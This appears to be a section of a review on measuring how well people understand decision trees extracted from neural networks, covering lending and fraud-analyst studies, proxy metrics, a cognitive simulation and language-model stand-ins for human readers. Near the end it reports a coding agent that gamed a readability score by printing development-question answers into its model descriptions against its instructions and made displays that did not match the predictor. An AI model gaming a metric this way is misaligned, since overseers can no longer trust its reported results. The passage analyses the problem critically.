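All seven officers correctly predicted the model's output in a forward simulation task. Seven people guessing between two outcomes would all be right only once in 128 times. But with one answer each, the result is also statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 59%. The officers then saw the model's prediction along with the tree and decided whether to grant the loan, and all seven agreed with the model. They could have agreed because they understood the model, because they deferred to it or because the case was easy. Nobody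 made the decision with the prediction alone, so the result doesn't show what the tree contributed.

Six of the seven preferred the tree to the same content written as rules. Like the doctors who found short rules unconvincing, most of the experts thought more attributes would have improved the explanations. Demajo and colleagues add that the officers' limited knowledge of the dataset made the explanations harder to understand. The data came from an American credit-scoring company, and the SuRE study used data from the same company's modelling challenge. The Benelux reports used banks' own records but did not test the explanations with readers, while the two studies with professionals used data from elsewhere.

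### What a field test would need to record

A fraud detection study is a useful template for a field test, although its explanations were lists of influential attributes instead of rules. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had three professional analysts review real online orders that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 orders in each of seven conditions, two of which showed explanations made from random or irrelevant attributes.

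The researchers also weighted mistakes by cost. Approving a fraudulent order counted as a loss of three times its value, and declining a legitimate one as 0.8 times its value. Each referral to a senior colleague added ten minutes to the decision time.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Revenue lost through mistakes | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 s | 9.5% | 12% |
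| Details and the model's risk score | 51.3 s | 8.9% | 24% |
| Details, score and a genuine explanation | 57.7 to 67.3 s | 9.7% to 11.6% | 27% to 36% |

Explanations made the analysts slower and more confident, without significantly changing the cost of their mistakes. Random and irrelevant explanations led to similar losses. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reported an earlier test with the same analysts, in which explanations appeared to improve accuracy. But that test treated all mistakes as equally costly, and half of its orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later test. Results from an artificial mix of cases may therefore not apply to daily work.

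For lending, a similar test would compare officers who see only the application, officers who also see the network's output, and officers who see the extracted model as well. A fourth group could see a tree of the same size extracted from a different network, to check whether the tree's content matters. If researchers recorded only the loan decisions and the extracted model made no difference to them, they couldn't tell whether officers had misread the model or had understood it and learned nothing useful.

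The test would therefore need to record several things about each officer's understanding:

- what the officer expects the network to do before seeing the extracted model, since experience alone may supply the right answer
- predictions for new applicants, including some for whom the extracted model and the network disagree, scored against both
- proposed changes to refused applications, checked by running the changed applications through the network
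- answers to inspection questions about the network as a whole
- time and confidence for each answer, separate from any overall rating of the model.

In the *Explanation Navigator* (2026) credit study, online participants answered comprehension questions about two applicants they had not seen before, then separately rated how easy the explanation was to understand. One question asked whether a particular attribute was the most important for all applicants, which can identify people who wrongly generalise from a single case.

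Two difficulties are specific to lending with extracted models. Past records show repayment only for people who got a loan, so researchers can't easily score a decision to approve someone the bank refused. An officer who has studied a tree may also remember it in later conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues could use the same three analysts across conditions because each order came with its own explanation. However, they showed the conditions in a fixed sequence and thought the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations by the end. A tree describes the whole network, so a fair comparison needs far more than seven officers, with different officers in each group.

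## Predicting human comprehension without new participants

The result of a field test like this would apply to only one tree, and an analyst who has to choose among 50 extracted trees can't run 50 such tests. Some researchers therefore write programs that estimate from the model alone how well people would understand it. The simplest programs count rules and leaves, while more elaborate ones are meant to imitate more closely what a reader does. An estimate is only useful if it matches the answers of real people, preferably people whose data wasn't used to build the program.

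### Running time and program size

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare policies that have no common unit to count, such as trees and small networks. They measured how long a computer takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The two measures correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability.

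Ordinary software makes such a comparison meaningless, because one short command can set off thousands of multiplications. The researchers therefore "unfold" every policy first, rewriting it as a plain Python program that performs each operation in sequence. One example policy drives a car out of a valley. Its unfolded program calculates a score for each of three actions, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and then finds the highest. Someone with a calculator could follow the same steps. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same result whatever their size, which contradicts earlier evidence that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it.

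The researchers trained about 40,000 trees, oblique trees, linear models and small networks to copy larger networks, far more than anyone could test on people. They compared their conclusions with earlier work instead of testing any of the models on new readers. Trees ran faster than networks, which agrees with user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations. But a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which agrees with Lipton's claim that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

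This is weak validation because Lipton's claim is an argument, not a finding about readers. The two proxies also rank trees and networks in opposite orders, so one of them would have matched whichever order is right for people. The researchers also found that networks with worse scores took longer to verify (that is, to prove that they never take a given action in given situations), but this only compares one computer measurement with another.

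Running time has much the same limits as Slack and colleagues' operation count. For trees alone, it should mostly follow the average path length. When trees are compared with equations, running time probably understates how much harder the equations are for people, because Python multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them. By these proxies, a small network offered the best compromise between reward and interpretability in a spacecraft-landing game, and a tree did in Pong. It is still unclear whether people would find that network readable.

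### Predictors learned from people's answers

Researchers can also test people on some trees and fit a statistical model that predicts the results from the trees' characteristics. Confalonieri and colleagues' complexity formula is a very limited example of this, in that one of its constants comes from a regression on people's responses.

In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. A tree with more rules can teach people more, but too many rules may overload them. The researchers found that comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree, and they trained a machine learning model to predict comprehension. They could then use the predictions to choose a suitable tree. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, they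 found significant improvements in both understanding and classification.

This is a much better test than Kohler and colleagues' comparison with earlier work, because the researchers developed the predictor on one disease and then checked with people whether it was useful on another. But a significant improvement can still be small, and two medical problems are a narrow basis for choosing trees about loans. The participants were also learning to classify cases themselves. The best tree for that purpose may be too simple for an auditor, who can keep the tree in view and needs it to match the network closely.

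A learned predictor also depends on the characteristics that researchers give it. If it uses only a tree's depth and number of leaves, it does not account for what the questions are about, and neither does Confalonieri and colleagues' formula. A learned predictor's estimates are also unreliable for trees unlike those in the original experiments.

### A simulated reader

Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a cognitive model that simulates how someone reads, remembers and uses an explanation. They based it on the strategies that students described while thinking aloud.

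With the tree in view, the simulated reader follows the case's path from the top to a leaf, taking one second to read each attribute or threshold. When the tree is out of view, the simulated reader has to recall each attribute, threshold, branch and leaf label from memory. Every stored item has an activation:

activation = ln(Σ 1/√t) − mismatches + noise

Here t is the number of seconds since each earlier use of the item, and mismatches are the details of the item that differ from what the reader is trying to recall. The reader recalls the item with the highest activation, if that activation exceeds a minimum.

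Suppose a tree tests alcohol twice, with different thresholds. The reader needs the lower test's threshold, last used 100 seconds ago. Its activation is ln(1/10) = −2.3, ignoring noise. The upper test's threshold was used 100 and 4 seconds ago, so its activation is ln(1/10 + 1/2) = −0.5, minus 1 because it belongs to the wrong test. The resulting −1.5 is still higher than the correct threshold's activation, so the simulated reader uses the wrong number. One student in the think-aloud study made this kind of mistake.

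CoXAM also assumes that close comparisons are harder. It adds up the case's distance from each threshold on its path, and a larger total makes a correct answer faster and more likely. Adding the distances is doubtful for trees. A case that barely passes three thresholds gets a larger total than one that barely passes a single threshold, so the simulated reader is more likely to be right about it, even though a person making three close comparisons has more chances to make a mistake.

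Finally, CoXAM chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value = probability of success − cost per second × expected seconds

If each extra second counts as a loss of two percentage points of accuracy, a strategy that takes two seconds longer must be at least four points more accurate to be worth using. For participants who saw both trees and weights, the simulation mostly followed the tree. On the wine data, a shortcut based on the weights was slightly more accurate, but the simulation still mostly followed the tree because that took 9.1 seconds and the shortcut took 11.1. According to the simulation, about 43% of the tree group's answers in the counterfactual task came from repeating an earlier change, which was quick but rarely worked.

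### How well the simulation fits

CoXAM closely reproduced the average accuracy of the human participants. The comparison covered 12 conditions (two datasets, three types of explanation, and with or without the explanation in view). When the task was to predict the network's output, CoXAM's accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' accuracy and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual tasks, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. With only 12 conditions, the rough 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.70 to 0.97 for predicting the output and 0.25 to 0.92 for counterfactual tasks.

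The researchers fitted three parameters to each participant's 40 predictions, then compared the simulation with the same participants' results, so these figures don't show how well CoXAM would predict new people's performance. The 12 conditions also combine simpler and more complex trees, so the correlation can't show whether CoXAM would pick the more readable of two trees.

The researchers also compared CoXAM with a much simpler stand-in that always follows the tree, apart from a fixed rate of random mistakes. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each parameter it has to fit:

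BIC = 2 × misfit + k × ln(n)

Misfit is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the stand-in gives a higher probability to the answers people gave. The number of fitted parameters, k, is three for CoXAM and one for the simple stand-in, and n is the number of answers. With 40 answers, each parameter adds about 3.7. Lower values are better for both measures.

| People who saw the tree | Misfit, CoXAM | Misfit, simple stand-in | BIC, CoXAM | BIC, simple stand-in |
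|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 18.9 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| Mushrooms | 20.7 | 21.7 | 52.5 | 47.1 |

For mushrooms, CoXAM fitted the answers slightly better than the simple stand-in, which assumes that people follow the tree and sometimes slip. The improvement was too small to justify two extra parameters, so simulating memory and effort added little. For wine, CoXAM was clearly better. The stand-in did hardly better than always guessing 50%, which would give a misfit of 27.7.

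CoXAM gives people's actual answers a probability of about 60% on average (geometric mean). It therefore matches group averages much better than individual answers. Group averages are enough to choose between two trees, but not to identify which loan officers will misread one.

### Language models as readers

A language model can answer thousands of questions about a tree in the time it takes to recruit one participant. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of participants for forward simulation, though with explanations based on concepts instead of trees. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people, not as a replacement for one.

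One of the earlier attempts comes from Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the best of five reconstructions. (Kohler and colleagues describe it as a measure of perplexity, which is how unexpected a language model finds a text, but the score doesn't use perplexity.)

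The researchers tested the score on programs they had made harder to read. For policies that play a strategy game, the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original in 94.5% of situations. This fell to 86.6% when they added 10 useless lines to each program and to 73.2% when they added 23. A different program picked at random from the same set agreed with the original 73.3% of the time, so the explanations were almost no help once 23 lines had been added.

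Bashir and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would also find the longer programs harder. The assumption is plausible because a reader has to work out that the extra lines do nothing. But the experiments on rule sets suggest that people lose little time on lines they can skip, so the score may well exaggerate the effect of padding.

### Comparisons with human answers

Work in 2025 and 2026 has compared language models with people more directly, with mixed results, though mostly on explanations other than trees and rules. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language models and people gave significantly different ratings for satisfaction, completeness and usefulness. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people made 400 judgments, using written descriptions of objectives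 to score a model's responses. Their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with a language model's, so one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that the ratings of larger language models agreed more closely with people's. People and models both rated longer explanations higher, but people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. Simulated readers could therefore give a reasonable average rating but miss a minority who find an explanation baffling.

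*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, which repeated adapted versions of five human studies with 14 language models. It looked only at whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people. A model can get the order right even if all its scores are too high, as long as its errors are similar for each explanation. In one of the studies, people who learned about blood alcohol from counterfactual explanations answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations. If a model's scores were 10 points too high for both, the order would stay the same, but it would be reversed if they were 10 points too high for counterfactual explanations and 13 for causal ones (73.6% against 74.4%).

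One of the five studies included surrogate decision rules. Seventy healthcare professionals had each used one of three displays to improve a model, and two of the displays included the rules. The rankings of 12 of the 14 language models were positively correlated with the human ranking, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five. Three displays can be ranked in only six ways, and half of these correlate positively with the human ranking, so a positive result for any single model is weak evidence. Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to complement studies with people.

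Comparing rankings also doesn't show how large a difference is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how people and language models rated the accuracy of news headlines. The language models could recover whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size. This is a serious limitation for extraction, because an analyst needs to know the size of the effect to judge whether a simpler tree would prevent enough mistakes to make up for its lower fidelity.

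Another problem is that a capable language model may make no mistakes with small trees. It would then score 100% with both Trepan and Trepan Reloaded, and miss the difference that human readers showed. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work by Aher and colleagues that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion" when language models replaced participants. Asking a model to imitate a particular kind of person isn't a reliable solution. In another experiment the paper describes, different models gave significantly different answers when given the same description of a person.

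More capable models may therefore be better at imitating people's ratings but worse at imitating their mistakes. The formats that are easy for these models may also differ from those that are easy for people. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts oblique rules from networks that control continuous actions, and uses a language model as an extra judge of how explainable the rules are. A language model that multiplies decimals easily could rate a rule as explainable even if most people would struggle to work out its weighted sum.

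### When a model is optimised for its stand-in

Even moderate errors in a stand-in can mislead an analyst who uses it to choose among many models. Suppose people would classify 80% of cases correctly with any of 100 trees, and the stand-in's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 92.5% on average, but people would still classify only 80% of cases correctly with the tree that received it. This overestimate grows with the number of trees compared.

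Errors are worse when they are systematic, because an algorithm can learn to exploit them. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, although its models were meant to be read by AI agents rather than people. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a prediction model to improve both its accuracy and its readability score. The score was the share of questions that a language model answered correctly from the prediction model's printed description alone. Typical questions were what the prediction model predicts for a given case, or which input would produce a given output.

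The researchers used 43 questions during development and held out another 157. Some models did well on the development questions but much worse on the held-out ones. The researchers inspected these models and found that they often printed the answers to the development questions in their own descriptions, even though the agent's instructions prohibited this.

New questions expose this kind of cheating, but not every mismatch between a description and a model. In eight of ten leading models in the study, the agent had optimised the display separately from the predictor. One printed a single slope for an attribute but used a more detailed calculation for its predictions. Such a description has the same weakness as an extracted tree with low fidelity.

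Singh and colleagues also replaced the language model that answered the questions. The new scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with the old ones, so the results didn't depend on one particular model. But this only shows agreement between language models, and the researchers write that it is unclear how well the score reflects readability for people.

For similar reasons, Bashir and colleagues warn against using their own score as a target. A language model could explain a neural network by listing its structure and every weight, and a second model could rebuild the network from that list. The network might then get a perfect score even though people couldn't read it. The ban on technical language is meant to prevent this, but a system that optimised the score could find ways around it.

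Even when a measure is accurate, improving its score beyond a certain point may not help readers. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted charts, 14 participants identified the classifier's rule when the highlights were fully correct, 17 when they were 85% correct, four at 70% and two at 55%. An algorithm that raised correctness from 55% to 85% would probably have helped readers a great deal. Raising it from 85% to 100% would have improved the score further, with no sign of a benefit to readers.

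Testing the final choice with people guards against all of these problems and takes far fewer participants than testing every candidate. An analyst could use a stand-in to pick one tree out of 100, then test whether readers do better with it than with a tree of equal fidelity picked only for having few leaves. If they don't, the stand-in was no more useful than counting leaves.
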